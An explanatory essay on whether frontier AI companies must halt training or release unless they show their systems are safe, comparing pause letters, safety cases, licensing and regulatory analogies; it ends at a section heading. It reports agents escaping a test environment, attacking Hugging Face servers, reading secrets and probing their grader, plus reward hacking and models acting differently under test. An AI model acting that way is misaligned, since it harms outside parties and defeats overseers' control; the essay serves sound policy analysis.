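# Should AI companies stop if they cannot show that their systems are safe?

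## Background: how frontier models are built and where a company could stop

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Some researchers and campaigners argue that such a company must stop training its most capable models, stop releasing them, or close altogether, unless it can show that those models are safe enough. This demand became prominent in 2023. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several of the companies called for slower development but not a stop.

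As of December 2026, the leading developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also build very capable models, and the best Chinese ones trail the leaders by some months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was describing progress since the summer as drastically faster still, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

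### How a model comes about

A frontier model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Because no person writes the weights, a developer cannot tell what a finished model will do by reading them, the way an engineer might check a bridge by reading its drawings.

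Developers first collect enormous amounts of text, images and other material and filter it, sometimes removing dangerous knowledge. The model then goes through pre-training, the first and largest training stage, in which it learns to predict text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

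A company can stop at this stage by not starting its next run or by switching off one that is under way. This is the most clear-cut place to stop, because a large run is expensive and needs a great deal of equipment in one or a few places. It is also where there is the least evidence. Before the run there is no model to test, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so any safety argument has to rest on earlier models and forecasts.

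Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet trained for a particular use. Developers then train it further. The most relevant part of that training here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to how well it scores. For example, the model may try to repair a faulty program, and an automatic grader checks whether the repair works. Such tasks require the model to run code and use software tools. A model equipped to plan and carry out many steps with little supervision is called an agent, and models become good agents largely during this stage.

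A developer can suspend a reinforcement learning run and resume it later, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule that stopped only new pre-training would therefore let a company keep improving the base models it already had.

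The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses the model itself, often before the public has access. Staff and automated agents use the new model to write software and run experiments, including experiments that lead to its successor. Stopping here could mean withdrawing the model from staff or not using it for certain kinds of work.

Most leading developers release a model through an app or a programming interface and keep its weights on their own computers, so they can still restrict the service or shut it down. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The safeguards on these open-weight models are easier to remove, and nobody can recall the models after publication, so the developer's last chance to stop is before publishing them.

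### Catastrophic risk and misalignment

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or the breakdown of global systems. AI could cause such harm if people use it for destructive ends, or if the model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is called misalignment.

The standard example of misuse is making a biological weapon. Models can already supply details about pathogens and laboratory instructions at an expert's level, and the fear is that a person with little training could use them to make a weapon that now takes a specialist. Several developers tested new models for this risk in 2025, could not rule it out, and released the models anyway with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would hinder an attacker.

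Misalignment is less familiar, but it is easier to understand in light of how reinforcement learning works. Training strengthens whatever behavior raises a model's score, but the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and cheating can raise it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. A model that learns to fool the grader in a coding exercise is a nuisance, but the same habit would be more worrying in a much more capable system.

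An incident in July 2026 illustrated that worry. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how several models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. They also tried to get into the grader that marked their performance. The figures come from OpenAI's own technical report, and a company has little reason to exaggerate such a failure.

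The July attack was a small case of lost control that hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for something far worse, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that is just as badly aligned might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident alone cannot establish that forecast, but it does show that agents can pick targets their developer never gave them and attack them successfully.

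Estimates of the chance that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster vary and rest on judgement. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical answer was 5 percent. It was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems.

### Why a rule about release may come too late

Public release is a sensible checkpoint for misuse by outsiders. Someone trying to build a biological weapon cannot use a model that only the developer's staff can access, unless somebody steals the weights.

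A misaligned model can act on the outside world before it is released, because it already has tools during training and testing, and the systems meant to contain it have flaws. Models under test carried out the Hugging Face attack. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before deployment. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools. A law requiring proof of safety before release would not have applied to any of these events.

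A check at release would also come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses a model to speed up AI research and build a stronger successor, then uses that successor to build another. This can happen before the public sees any of the models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

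OpenAI has moved towards earlier checks. In September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, it set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Stopping earlier prevents more kinds of harm, but it forces a decision on less evidence. Much of what we know about misalignment comes from training capable models and watching what they do, and a rule that halts the work at the first stage also cuts off that source of knowledge. Amodei says current models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

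### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The best-known early version of the demand is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter, which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market.

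The letter also stated a principle that would apply beyond the six-month pause: developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that confidence should grow with the size of the possible effects. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The fixed pause is hard to reconcile with the principle, because six months could pass without anyone becoming more confident.

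Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had spent some twenty years on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised that weakness in TIME on 29 March 2023. He had declined to sign the letter because it asked for too little. He argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. Making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, he wrote, and a first failure with such a system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of the large computer clusters used for them. His conclusion depends heavily on the premise that nobody would survive a first failure. A reader who thinks that people would survive early failures and learn from them can accept the rest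 of the argument and still favour something milder.

No leading developer paused in response. Looking back, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and there was little to learn from studying them for longer. The campaign continued, and in September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The 2023 letter had instead defined its pause by length of time.

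By 2026 people inside the companies were raising similar concerns. The employees who signed the July statement wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a halt. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

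On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He said that staff at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, while staff at Anthropic understood them but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and his complaint was about where the pressure to race would lead.

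Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

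Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published the essay calling for a slower pace. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, with other forces still pushing for acceleration. The agreement was about pace, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. In the same passage, he conceded that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

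### The question

Comparing that concession with the 2023 letter shows where the two sides disagree. The letter's principle was to build only once there is confidence that the risks are manageable, while Amodei's is to keep building, carefully and more slowly, unless Anthropic comes to believe that it cannot be done safely. Few people on either side would stop the next system on safety grounds if there were convincing evidence that it was safe enough, and hardly anyone would defend building it if there were convincing evidence that it would cause a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether a company should go ahead when nobody can show either that the next system is safe or that it is dangerous, as was the case with the biological weapons tests of 2025.

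## What a conditional halt is, and how it differs from a pause, a ban and an ordinary safety rule

A conditional halt is a rule that requires a developer to stop a stated activity unless and until it has shown that the activity is safe enough. The developer has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce convincing evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the activity must stop.

Safety-case-based pacing, a scheme under debate in late 2026, comes close to this definition. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes it as a rule under which a company that wants to deploy a model must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. A safety case is a structured argument, backed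 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the scheme is the wrong one for now.

### The seven parts

Applying a conditional halt requires knowing whom it covers, what triggers it, what the developer must show, who judges, what stops, what allows a restart, and which exceptions apply.

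A halt can apply to one company or to all of them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a pledge that bound only Anthropic, while the open letter of the same year asked every AI laboratory to stop.

The trigger is the event that makes the duty apply. It may be routine, such as the start of any large training run, or it may be a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt are required. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. A model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet this threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported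 that, after further evaluations, the company believed it did. The preliminary evidence would have been enough to trigger a rule covering models that may meet the threshold, but not a rule limited to models that do. The wording of the trigger therefore settles part of the burden of proof before any argument about safety begins.

What the developer must show depends on a risk threshold and a required level of confidence. The threshold is a stated probability or severity of harm above which the activity is not allowed, and the level of confidence is how sure the judge must be that the risk is below it. A rule might tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe without specifying whether a careful estimate is enough evidence. The phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" in the 2023 letter sets the level of confidence but not the amount of risk that counts as safe.

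Westover's scheme has outside auditors judge whether a developer has shown that its system is safe, while Anthropic's pledge left that judgment to Anthropic. A developer that judges its own evidence has a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to find it adequate.

The activity a company must stop can differ from the one that triggered the duty to stop. In Westover's scheme, a company is reviewed when it wants to deploy a model, but a failed review halts development. Other conditions are narrower. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. Failing it would limit how many staff could use the model, but would not by itself end training.

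A halt also needs a condition for ending it. In Westover's scheme, the halt ends once the auditors' concerns have been answered. A halt may also have exceptions. Anthropic's pledge allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A broader exception that applied whenever a rival continued development would turn the rule into a competitor-contingent commitment, which binds a company only if its competitors behave in a stated way or only while it is ahead of them.

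### What other rules do with inconclusive evidence

A conditional halt keeps work stopped when a developer has tested a model at length and still cannot tell whether it is dangerous. Most of the rules that people confuse with it handle this case differently.

A pause of fixed length, such as the six months in the 2023 letter, ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. That objection has less force against a halt that ends only when there is evidence of safety, although rivals could still gain ground in the meantime. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, which means setting the speed of development according to how well security and institutions are coping. Under pacing, doubt is a reason to slow development but not necessarily to stop it.

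A ban stays in force whatever the evidence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. A developer that exceeded such a cap would break the rule even with excellent evidence that its model was safe. A conditional halt can have the same effect in practice if nobody can meet its standard. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a conditional halt gives a developer that wants to resume a reason to fund safety research that it would not have under a flat ban.

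A conditional halt is most often confused with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a named capability, and to delay if they are not. Work continues unless somebody finds the capability, so doubt about whether a model is dangerous does not stop it. OpenAI, for example, promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard "when proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That promise has no effect until someone concludes that the risk is unacceptable. Once a model has reached the named capability, though, an if-then commitment works much like a conditional halt, because the company must then have the safeguards and ought to wait if it cannot tell whether they are good enough.

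Whether licensing amounts to a conditional halt depends on what the licence is for. A licence that certifies a company's staff and procedures leaves the company free to train a model that nobody understands. If a company needs a licence for each new model, and the agency grants one only on proof of safety, the requirement is a conditional halt. Amodei proposes a weaker rule, under which the government could block any release, internal training or internal deployment that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. If the agency cannot decide, the company has to wait under the licensing requirement but can carry on under Amodei's proposal.

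Under liability, a company that is unsure whether its system is safe may proceed, but it must pay if the system causes harm. Aguirre would hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable, which means that they pay whether or not they were careless. Amodei prefers liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care, and also wants regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is not enough alone because "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Where losses are smaller, the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful without any official having to judge the evidence in advance.

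An ordinary safety rule requires a company to take certain steps, such as running tests, publishing a risk assessment or reporting incidents. A company that takes every step has obeyed the rule, even if the results are alarming or inconclusive. These duties are useful, and a conditional halt would rely on the evidence they produce, but none of them makes permission to proceed depend on what that evidence shows.

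### Four texts compared

Anthropic's 2023 pledge sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever a model reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute released a poll with the statement, in which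 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute was campaigning on the question it polled, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before progress goes beyond each successive capability threshold. The same month, Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. According to the terms quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026),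 the period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially at its discretion.

| Text | Whom it covers | What triggers it | What the developer must show | Who judges | What stops | What allows a restart | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Anthropic | A model reaches the next safety level | That the safeguards for the level are in place (blank above level 3) | Anthropic | Scaling, deployment or both | Safeguards in place | Extreme emergency |
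| Statement on Superintelligence | Everyone, by implication | Any development of superintelligence | That it will be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public (procedure blank) | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Blank |
| OpenAI's proposal | Every frontier laboratory | A capability threshold (level blank) | Sufficient safeguards (standard blank) | Blank | Progress beyond the threshold (stage blank) | The demonstration itself | None in the two principles |
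| Amodei's waiting period | Frontier developers | A new model with significantly greater capabilities | Nothing | An agency, which may only lengthen the wait | Use of the model to improve later ones | The end of the period | None in the basic rule |

The Statement is the clearest conditional halt of the four, despite its use of the word "prohibition". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He is right about its form but leaves out its second condition, public buy-in, which is separate from safety. A developer that had flawlessly demonstrated its system's safety would still have to wait for public buy-in.

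The Statement is also vague about its trigger. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet the first definition years before the second. Even with one agreed definition, a developer may not know before a training run whether the resulting system will qualify.

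OpenAI's second principle is also a conditional halt in form, but most of its parts are missing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. They did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares the post's title, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because the principle would bind OpenAI once someone specified the missing parts, but it is fair to say that the principle does not limit OpenAI now.

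Amodei's waiting period leaves few terms unspecified, but it is a fixed pause that restarts with each much stronger model. Unless the agency steps in, a company may go ahead when the period ends, even if it has learned nothing. Anthropic's pledge is the most complete of the four, and it is an if-then commitment under which the company judges itself.

### Four hard cases

Imagine that a developer has run every test it knows and found nothing wrong. Under an if-then commitment it may proceed. Under a conditional halt the clean result counts only as far as the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous, and *d* the probability that the tests expose a dangerous model. If harmless models always pass, the probability that a model which passed is nonetheless dangerous is

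*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 10 percent and tests that catch half of all dangerous models, a clean result lowers the risk only to about 5 percent. Tests that catch 95 percent of them lower it to about 0.6 percent. Lowering it to one in a million would require tests that miss no more than about nine in every million dangerous models. These numbers are only illustrative, but the remaining risk depends on how often the tests miss a dangerous model, so a developer has to produce evidence about its tests as well as the results. That evidence is harder to produce if a misaligned model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

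Under this definition, a developer must show that each activity is safe, not that the company as a whole is. If a model is safe to sell but its successor is not safe to train, the developer may go on selling the old model but must hold off on training the new one. A conditional halt therefore costs far less than closing the company. Evidence about the old model does not automatically apply to the new one. OpenAI acknowledges that complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability, and gives this as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

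The rule has to say that training stops. If it covers only deployment, the company can build the dangerous successor and keep it in-house. Westover compares a rule that acts only on dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, where the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. The rule also needs to treat selling the old model separately from using it in research, since a model that is harmless to customers may make the unsafe successor possible.

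Suppose next that a model is safe in its developer's hands, but someone could steal the weights. A safety case that relies on the company's own monitoring and filters does not cover a stolen copy running without them. The developer therefore needs to show separately that it can hold the weights safely, and the evidence for this concerns the company's security more than the model's behaviour. It has to show this before it trains the model, because refusing to deploy weights that already exist does not protect them. After training, it can only improve its security or delete the weights. Westover raises a version of the problem that even deletion would not solve, in which bad actors steal the algorithmic discoveries of a company that has never built a dangerous model. A conditional halt on training or deployment would not address that risk, and a halt that covered research would have to be much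 wider.

The last case is a showing that convinced everyone until somebody found a flaw in it. "Until it has shown" is best read as giving permission only while the showing holds up, because if a single successful demonstration were enough, the developer could carry on despite the flaw. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and any safety argument that relied on that environment would have failed the same day. Not every mistake should reopen the question, since one faulty test among many may leave the conclusion intact. The judge has to decide whether the remaining evidence still meets the standard. The rule should also require the developer to report flaws, because a company that must stop when it finds a flaw has a motive not to look for one.

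If a developer cannot show that a model running on its own computers is safe, it withdraws the model, which is straightforward but expensive. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer do this, so before release it has to show that the model will stay safe despite flaws that nobody has found yet and whatever modifications outsiders later invent. Meeting the same standard of "safe enough" therefore takes much more evidence for an open release than for a service that the developer can switch off.

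## Who should have to prove what: the case for putting the burden on the developer

In April 2023 Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, wrote that some people who test models for dangerous abilities assumed a model was safe if they found no evidence that it was dangerous. He called this a dangerous precedent in *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023), a post he also published as *Shifting the burden of proof*. He wanted developers to have to produce evidence that their models are safe, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

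He compared this to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, and the comparison has since spread well beyond AI safety circles. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that models that might create security vulnerabilities should be released only after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In October Geoffrey Hinton called for a similar approval system (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

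### The argument and its weak points

The case for putting the burden on the developer has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe could be enormous and impossible to undo.
2. The developer knows more about its system than anyone else and takes most of the profit.
3. Weak tests are likely to miss a dangerous system.
4. When the evidence is inconclusive and a mistake could be permanent, uncertainty should count against going ahead.

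If all four are true, a developer that cannot show its system to be safe enough should stop.

Wasil's version of the first premise weighs the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Sceptics answer that this assumes the conclusion, since nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and people could have told a frightening story about most inventions. They argue that if every inventor had first had to disprove such a story, much of modern technology would have arrived late or not at all.

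A good reply is to split the burden in two. Whoever wants the rule must first show that a class of technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and only then must each developer show that its own system will not. For frontier AI, the first burden has been met reasonably well. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper that Wasil co-wrote, notes that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Few industry leaders have said anything like that about their own products. The signatures are little evidence of how likely the disaster is, but they are enough to make it fair to ask each company to show that its system will not cause one.

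The developer's superior knowledge matters because outsiders would otherwise have to prove danger with evidence they do not have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a summary of its model bill on liability, says that victims "can't prove what they can't see" when design and training choices stay inside a few laboratories. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, gives the same imbalance as a reason for its scheme. Profit matters because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no share in the gains. They also cannot rely on the developer's concern for its own survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept worse odds than humanity as a whole should.

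One objection is that the developer is the least suitable party to produce the evidence, because it knows the most and has the most to gain. This is a strong objection to letting companies certify themselves. It is weaker if the company produces the evidence and someone else judges it, provided that the judge can demand the raw results and has staff who understand them.

Weak testing raises a harder problem, because it hampers the developer as much as the auditor. A commenter on *Reframing the burden of proof* argued that Wasil's rule, read in the most obvious way, would ban all AI development, since nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. The commenter expected a looser reading to produce either a six-thousand-page document that only a large company could afford to write, or a proof of something narrow and irrelevant, such as the model never producing a racial slur.

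Wasil replied that regulating development is different from banning it. He is right in principle, but the critic was right about the immediate effect of the standard Wasil had in mind, safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Wasil conceded in his own post that researchers had no concrete answers yet about what evidence would meet it. Another commenter suggested the term "burden of evidence", because in practice a company will report that it spent a certain amount on attacking its model and found no problems. That wording is more realistic, but it risks allowing the inference Wasil had originally objected to, that a model is safe because tests found no problems. A numerical risk threshold is a better solution. Under it, the developer must show that the risk is low, which is less than proving there is none but more than reporting clean tests.

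One objection to the fourth premise is that nobody knows what the world loses by waiting, either. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, tried to answer this with a thought experiment in a 2023 opinion piece (The Hill, *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*). He imagined companies racing to build fusion power plants that promise almost unlimited clean energy, while experts cannot rule out that a larger plant would ignite the atmosphere. Most people would want the companies to stop, although the energy would be valuable and the disaster might never happen. The example works because the disaster would be permanent, unlike a needless delay. But it leaves out anyone who would die for lack of the energy, an omission that matters a great deal for AI.

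### What the main proposals require

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a rule based on this principle for the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain that November. The rule, which they called "gating critical experiments", uses the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of danger. Below a "danger threshold", developers would be free to proceed. Above it, they could not build or deploy a system until they had convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above a second, higher limit, building systems would be banned for everyone except a single multinational laboratory.

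Miotti and Wasil suggested that a company might have to show, for example, that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. They admitted that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". They took this as a sign of how dangerous the field was, and expected companies to find new methods if they wanted permission. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses a similar hope that developers would compete to produce convincing safety cases and so improve the techniques. Competition can help companies find a solution sooner if one exists, but they cannot know in advance whether one does.

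Their numbers were soon out of date. They proposed limiting training runs to 10^24 arithmetic operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Two years later, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposed a cap a thousand times higher and a licensing scheme based on both what a system can do and how much computation it uses.

Aguirre's tiers depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence (strong intelligence means matching human experts). A developer could train a system strong in only one of these without needing permission, and would need at most an approved safety case to deploy it. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register the training, then present a safety case and pass independent audits before deployment. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before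 training began, and deployment would require a guarantee that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number.

In his main text, Aguirre calls for quantitative guarantees before developers build the most capable systems, but his detailed tiers require only an approved plan at that point and leave the guarantee until deployment. Yet he also warns that it is dangerous to develop a system first and decide afterwards whether it is unsafe, because the pressure to use it would be enormous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) favoured licences for development partly because a model can leak or be stolen before deployment. The stricter requirement in Aguirre's main text fits this reasoning better, though developers would find it harder to satisfy because they would have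 no finished model to examine.

### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of these proposals point out that regulators in other dangerous industries already make companies produce the evidence of safety. In the US, the FDA does this for medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for nuclear power.

| Product | What the company must show | Who pays for the evidence | What makes the evidence possible | What frontier AI lacks |
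|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | It is safe and effective enough for a stated use | The drug company | Trials in people, starting small and growing | A trial that can reveal a catastrophe without causing one |
| Airliner | A failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, by convention less than once in a billion flight hours | The manufacturer | Measured failure rates of parts, and flight tests | Parts with known failure rates |
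| Nuclear reactor | Damage to the core is likely less than once in 10,000 years | The applicant, which also pays for the regulator's review | Models of how accidents unfold, and decades of operation | An agreed model of failure and a long operating record |

Evidence of safety is expensive. Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). A frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions on a single model could pay that much, but a university or a small company could not. This is a reason to limit the duty to prove safety to the most capable systems.

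Drug approval is a closer match for AI than it first appears. The FDA can approve a medicine whose mechanism nobody understands, because a good trial measures the effects directly. So the fact that nobody can read a neural network's weights does not by itself rule out approving an AI system. The agency also weighs benefits against risks, accepting severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. The analogy fails when it comes to trials. The first volunteers in a drug trial take small doses, and a bad result harms only them, whereas measuring how often a model causes a global catastrophe would require letting catastrophes happen. A model may also be able to recognise a test and act differently, while a drug has the same chemistry inside a trial and outside it.

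Engineers assess the safety of a new airliner by measuring how often each part fails and calculating how failures could combine, rather than by flying it for a billion hours before it is sold. A neural network has no comparable list of parts to test, and a flaw in one copy of a model is present in every copy. Aviation also shows that putting the burden of proof on the developer can fail when the regulator is too close to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing, which underestimated the danger of a new piece of flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

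Nuclear licensing has the most developed numerical safety goals, and advocates of AI regulation have sometimes misread them. Miotti and Wasil wrote that a developer must show a less than 0.1 percent chance that a reactor will raise cancer risks nearby. The actual goal, as *Affirmative safety* explains, is that the risk from a reactor should be no more than 0.1 percent of certain other risks people already face. For someone living near the plant, this means a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident of roughly one in two million a year. A regulator that copied the 0.1 percent as an absolute limit would allow a far greater danger.

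Regulators could set that goal because they know the background accident rate and engineers can estimate how much a reactor adds to it from an agreed account of how a core overheats. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that AI, unlike nuclear facilities, has no common scale for judging when a model has become dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level. Supporters can fairly answer that the first reactors had no long operating record either. Regulators made up for what they didn't know by requiring heavy containment and keeping reactors away from cities. The equivalent for AI would be a test environment that contains the model whatever it does, but OpenAI's test environment failed in July 2026.

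These industries are good precedents for making the developer gather the evidence and pay for it, but they give little reason to think an AI developer could meet the standard, because each regulator relies on measurements or theories that do not yet exist for AI.

### How much risk is worth taking

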